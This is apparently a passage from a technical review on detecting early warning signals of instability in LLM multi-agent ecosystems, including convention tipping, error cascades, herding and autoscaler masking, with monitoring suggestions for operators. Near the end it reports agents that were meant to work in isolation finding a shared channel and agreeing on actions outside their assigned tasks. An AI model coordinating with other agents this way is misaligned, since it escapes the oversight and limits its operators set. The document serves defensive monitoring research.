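For GPT-4o, the dominant eigenvalue ranged from −0.135 for a consensus on "man" to −0.940 for one on "young". A small disturbance takes about 7.4 interactions per agent to fade for "man" and 1.1 for "young". With Llama 3.1, both eigenvalues were positive for the pair "less" and "more", and large populations indeed failed to settle on either word. Flint and colleagues compared different words, but their method could also be used to follow one consensus as it becomes less stable.

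Their equations also imply that passive monitoring would miss slowing down at a full consensus. Every agent keeps repeating the same word, so the share of agents using it stays at 100 percent however close the eigenvalue is to zero. To detect the slowing, an operator would have to insert a few agents that remember using the other word and time how long the population takes to return to consensus.

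### Experiments that found a threshold

Other researchers have overturned a consensus using committed agents, which never change their choice. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model. The share can also depend on the direction of the change. In one DeepSeek population in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), 3 percent were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse took more than 63 percent. Some conventions that committed agents did not overturn directly changed when those agents first moved the population to a third word.

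*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) added a group of stubborn agents to a population of 50 and later removed it. A large enough group could leave the population in a new state even after it was removed. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) raised and then lowered the share of permanent believers in a claim. The population followed a different path on the way down, and the gap between the paths was much larger for implausible claims than for plausible ones. This gap, called hysteresis, is a sign of two stable states, but it can also appear if the share changes faster than the population can respond. Raising and lowering the share more slowly would distinguish between the two explanations.

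A threshold or a hysteresis loop doesn't give the recovery rate. But these experiments would make a good test of early warning signals, because an experimenter can change the share of committed agents slowly. Holding that share steady at each level would give time to measure the variance and autocorrelation of the fraction of agents using each word. The committed agents would also keep disturbing the others, which would supply the fluctuations missing from a full consensus.

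### The variable in the feedback loop

Deployed ecosystems could fail in ways that these experiments don't cover. We can only reason about those failures from their mechanisms, so the rest of this discussion is inference except where we cite a study. The best candidate for showing slowing down is usually a variable in the feedback loop, because its deviations feed back into it.

Take an error that spreads. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how an agent accepts a flawed input uncritically, builds on it and passes the result to others. The variable in the loop is the number of agents currently working from the error. Suppose that outside causes introduce new errors at random, and that each error leads to R further errors before someone corrects it. In the standard model of such a process, the number of active errors behaves as follows:

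| Outside errors per hour | Hours until correction | R | Mean number active | Variance | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 2 hours |
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 hours |

The last three rows have the same average number of errors, but only the last is close to R = 1, where errors multiply without limit. The ratio of variance to mean can identify that row because it equals 1/(1 − R), regardless of how many errors come from outside or how long they last. Recovery time alone can't, because longer-lasting errors slow recovery just as much.

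This distinction probably matters for real agents. *World Model Science* (2026) studied how errors build up in agents on long tasks. It found that simple persistence explains part of the pattern and found no sharply defined critical regime. The operator also needs to count each kind of error separately, because if 10,000 unrelated errors are active as well, the variance of the total rises by only about 10 percent between the first row and the last.

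Beliefs and fashions can spread in the same way. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, a few songs got far more than the rest, and the agents were worse than people at correcting these runaways. The cumulative count influences the agents' choices, but it is a poor metric because it never falls and its autocorrelation is always close to 1. The share of new recommendations that goes to each song would be better.

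When retries feed an overload, the queue and the number of attempts per original request are part of the feedback loop. But the simulations of metastable failures showed that both can look normal in a service that one large surge would disable.

In a price spiral, agents that have borrowed to buy an asset must sell when its price falls, which lowers the price further. The agents' debts and the depth of the market are then more likely than the price to show slowing down, because traders who expect the price to recover will buy early, and their buying removes the slow recovery. The price of computing time may be an exception. Nobody can store an hour of computing time, so nobody can buy it cheaply today and sell it next week, and its price could recover slowly.

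When cooperation breaks down, the variable in the feedback loop is the share of agents that still return favours, or the stock of whatever they share. Average output can rise as cooperation falls. In Zhang and colleagues' community, more power-seeking lowered the cooperation score from 0.9 to 0.7, while output per agent rose. Part of the reason may be that fewer agents survived to share the factories. Under the formula in their model, a factory with a capacity of 25 gives each worker about 1.0 unit a day when 25 share it and about 1.6 when 15 do.

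### Eight common metrics

The table applies this reasoning to metrics that operators commonly record. The loadings are judgements, and only experiments can confirm them.

| Metric | Likely loading on the slow direction | Main confound | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message rate | Low, unless messages trigger more messages | More users or tasks | Count replies per original message at the same number of tasks |
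| Latency | Moderate for overload, but timeouts limit it | Heavier load or longer requests | Compare periods with the same load and kind of request |
| Queue length | High for overload, none for beliefs | Ordinary slowing near capacity | Add batches of different sizes and time how long they take to clear |
| Error and retry rate | High if errors cause more errors | More outside errors, or errors that last longer | Follow one kind of error and compare its variance with its mean |
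| Prices and spreads | Low for most prices, moderate for spreads and depth | Larger shocks | Time the recovery of the spread after trades of equal size |
| Task completion | Low until late | Harder tasks, or loss of the weakest agents | Give fixed test tasks to a fixed group of agents |
| Share of agents holding one convention | High for conventions and beliefs | No fluctuations near full agreement | Insert a few dissenting agents and time the return |
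| Correlation between agents' actions | High if many agents take part in the slow direction | A shared model or shared inputs | Compare with copies that receive the same inputs but can't interact |

Queue length and the share of agents following a convention look like the most promising metrics, since each is part of a known feedback loop. But neither would help detect the kind of failure the other tracks, so the operator has to decide which failure to look for.

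*Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution* (2026) trains a model to predict how the content of agents' messages and the structure of their interactions normally change together, and raises an alarm when the prediction error is unusually large. According to the paper, changes in structure can trigger this alarm before the messages go visibly wrong. That could be useful, but an unusual pattern is not evidence of slower recovery, so the method needs its own tests for false alarms.

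### Agents that share a model

Agents built on the same model tend to receive the same shocks, such as a change to the model, an outage at its provider or a widely read news item. Boerlijst and colleagues found that when juveniles, adults and predators received identical noise, none of the three populations showed early warning signals before a collapse. Metrics of an agent ecosystem could also show no warning if shared shocks don't push the system along its slow direction.

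Suppose two equally large groups of agents are drifting apart, so the slow direction is the difference between their opinions. If shocks to the two groups have a correlation of 0.9, the noise driving this difference has a tenth of the variance it would have with independent shocks, and the warning signal in the spread of opinions shrinks in proportion. The variance of the noise on the groups' sum nearly doubles. Shared shocks can therefore hide a growing split while making the average opinion more volatile.

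Correlated noise also makes averages less useful when the slow direction involves every agent. If the noise in any two agents has a correlation of 0.1, averaging a thousand agents reduces the noise no more than averaging ten independent ones.

The correlation between agents' actions is especially hard to interpret. It would rise if the agents became more strongly coupled, but also if more of them switched to the same model, even if they never interacted. An operator could estimate the effect of sharing a model by giving the same inputs to isolated copies of the agents. Any additional correlation among the live agents would have to come from their interaction.

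Language models normally generate text partly at random, so agents with the same model and input don't always act alike. This adds some independent noise, though probably less when operators set the models to give more predictable answers.

Zhang and colleagues varied their agents' starting resources between 7 and 9 units and daily consumption between 0.9 and 1.1, partly to stop the agents from rising and falling together. Agents without income would therefore run out at different times between day 6 and day 10, whereas they would all run out on day 8 if each started with 8 units and consumed 1 a day. This variation is sensible in a simulation, but a deployed ecosystem may lack it, so the result may not carry over.

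### Metrics that a controller holds steady

Many services use autoscaling, which adds servers when load rises. This can hide slowing down from an operator who watches only latency. Suppose an autoscaler adds just enough capacity to keep average latency at 0.1 seconds. In the single-queue model used earlier for load, as traffic grows from 90 to 900 requests a second, the mean number of requests in the system rises from 9 to 90 and the recovery time rises from 3.8 to 36 seconds.

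A controller can also hide a complete loss of stability. Suppose a metric recovers at a rate of 1 by itself and a controller adds 10 to that rate. If the metric's own rate falls to −1, deviations would grow without the controller. With it, the total rate falls only from 11 to 9, and the variance rises by only 22 percent. The combined system is stable as long as the controller works. But once the controller reaches its limit, for instance because no more servers are available, the rate drops from 9 to −1 at once.

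Rate limits can make a metric vary less. If agents can send at most 1,000 messages a minute in total and always try to send more, the system delivers exactly 1,000 every minute, so the variance is zero. Any growth in demand appears only in the messages that the system rejects or delays.

Something similar may have happened in the beehives that Proverbio and colleagues studied, where temperature sometimes stayed steady while the number of bees fell. Bees warm and cool their hive, so a weakening colony might keep its temperature normal by working harder.

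Operators can record what the controller does as well as what it controls. For an autoscaler, this means the number of servers in use and how many more it can add. For a rate limit, it means the number of rejected requests, with first attempts and retries counted separately. These figures show how close the controller is to its limit, but not how the system would behave without it. Operators could test that by switching the controller off in a copy of the system and timing the copy's recovery from a small disturbance.

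### Changes that come too fast

All these metrics need time to show slower recovery, and agent ecosystems can change quickly. In their 2026 paper, Flint and colleagues mention agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a shared channel. They developed conventions within hours and agreed within days on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. If such a population takes two hours to recover from a disturbance, an estimate of its variance from three days of data has an error of about 24 percent. Finding a trend requires shorter windows, which would give larger errors.

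A model update can change conditions even faster. Flint and colleagues warn that new models could alter a population's thresholds and open vulnerabilities it didn't have before. If every agent switches to a new model overnight, the change is too abrupt for a warning to appear beforehand. Updating a few percent of the agents at a time would make the change gradual. At each stage, the operator could insert a few dissenting agents or a small batch of requests, measure how long the system takes to recover, and stop the update if recovery slowed.
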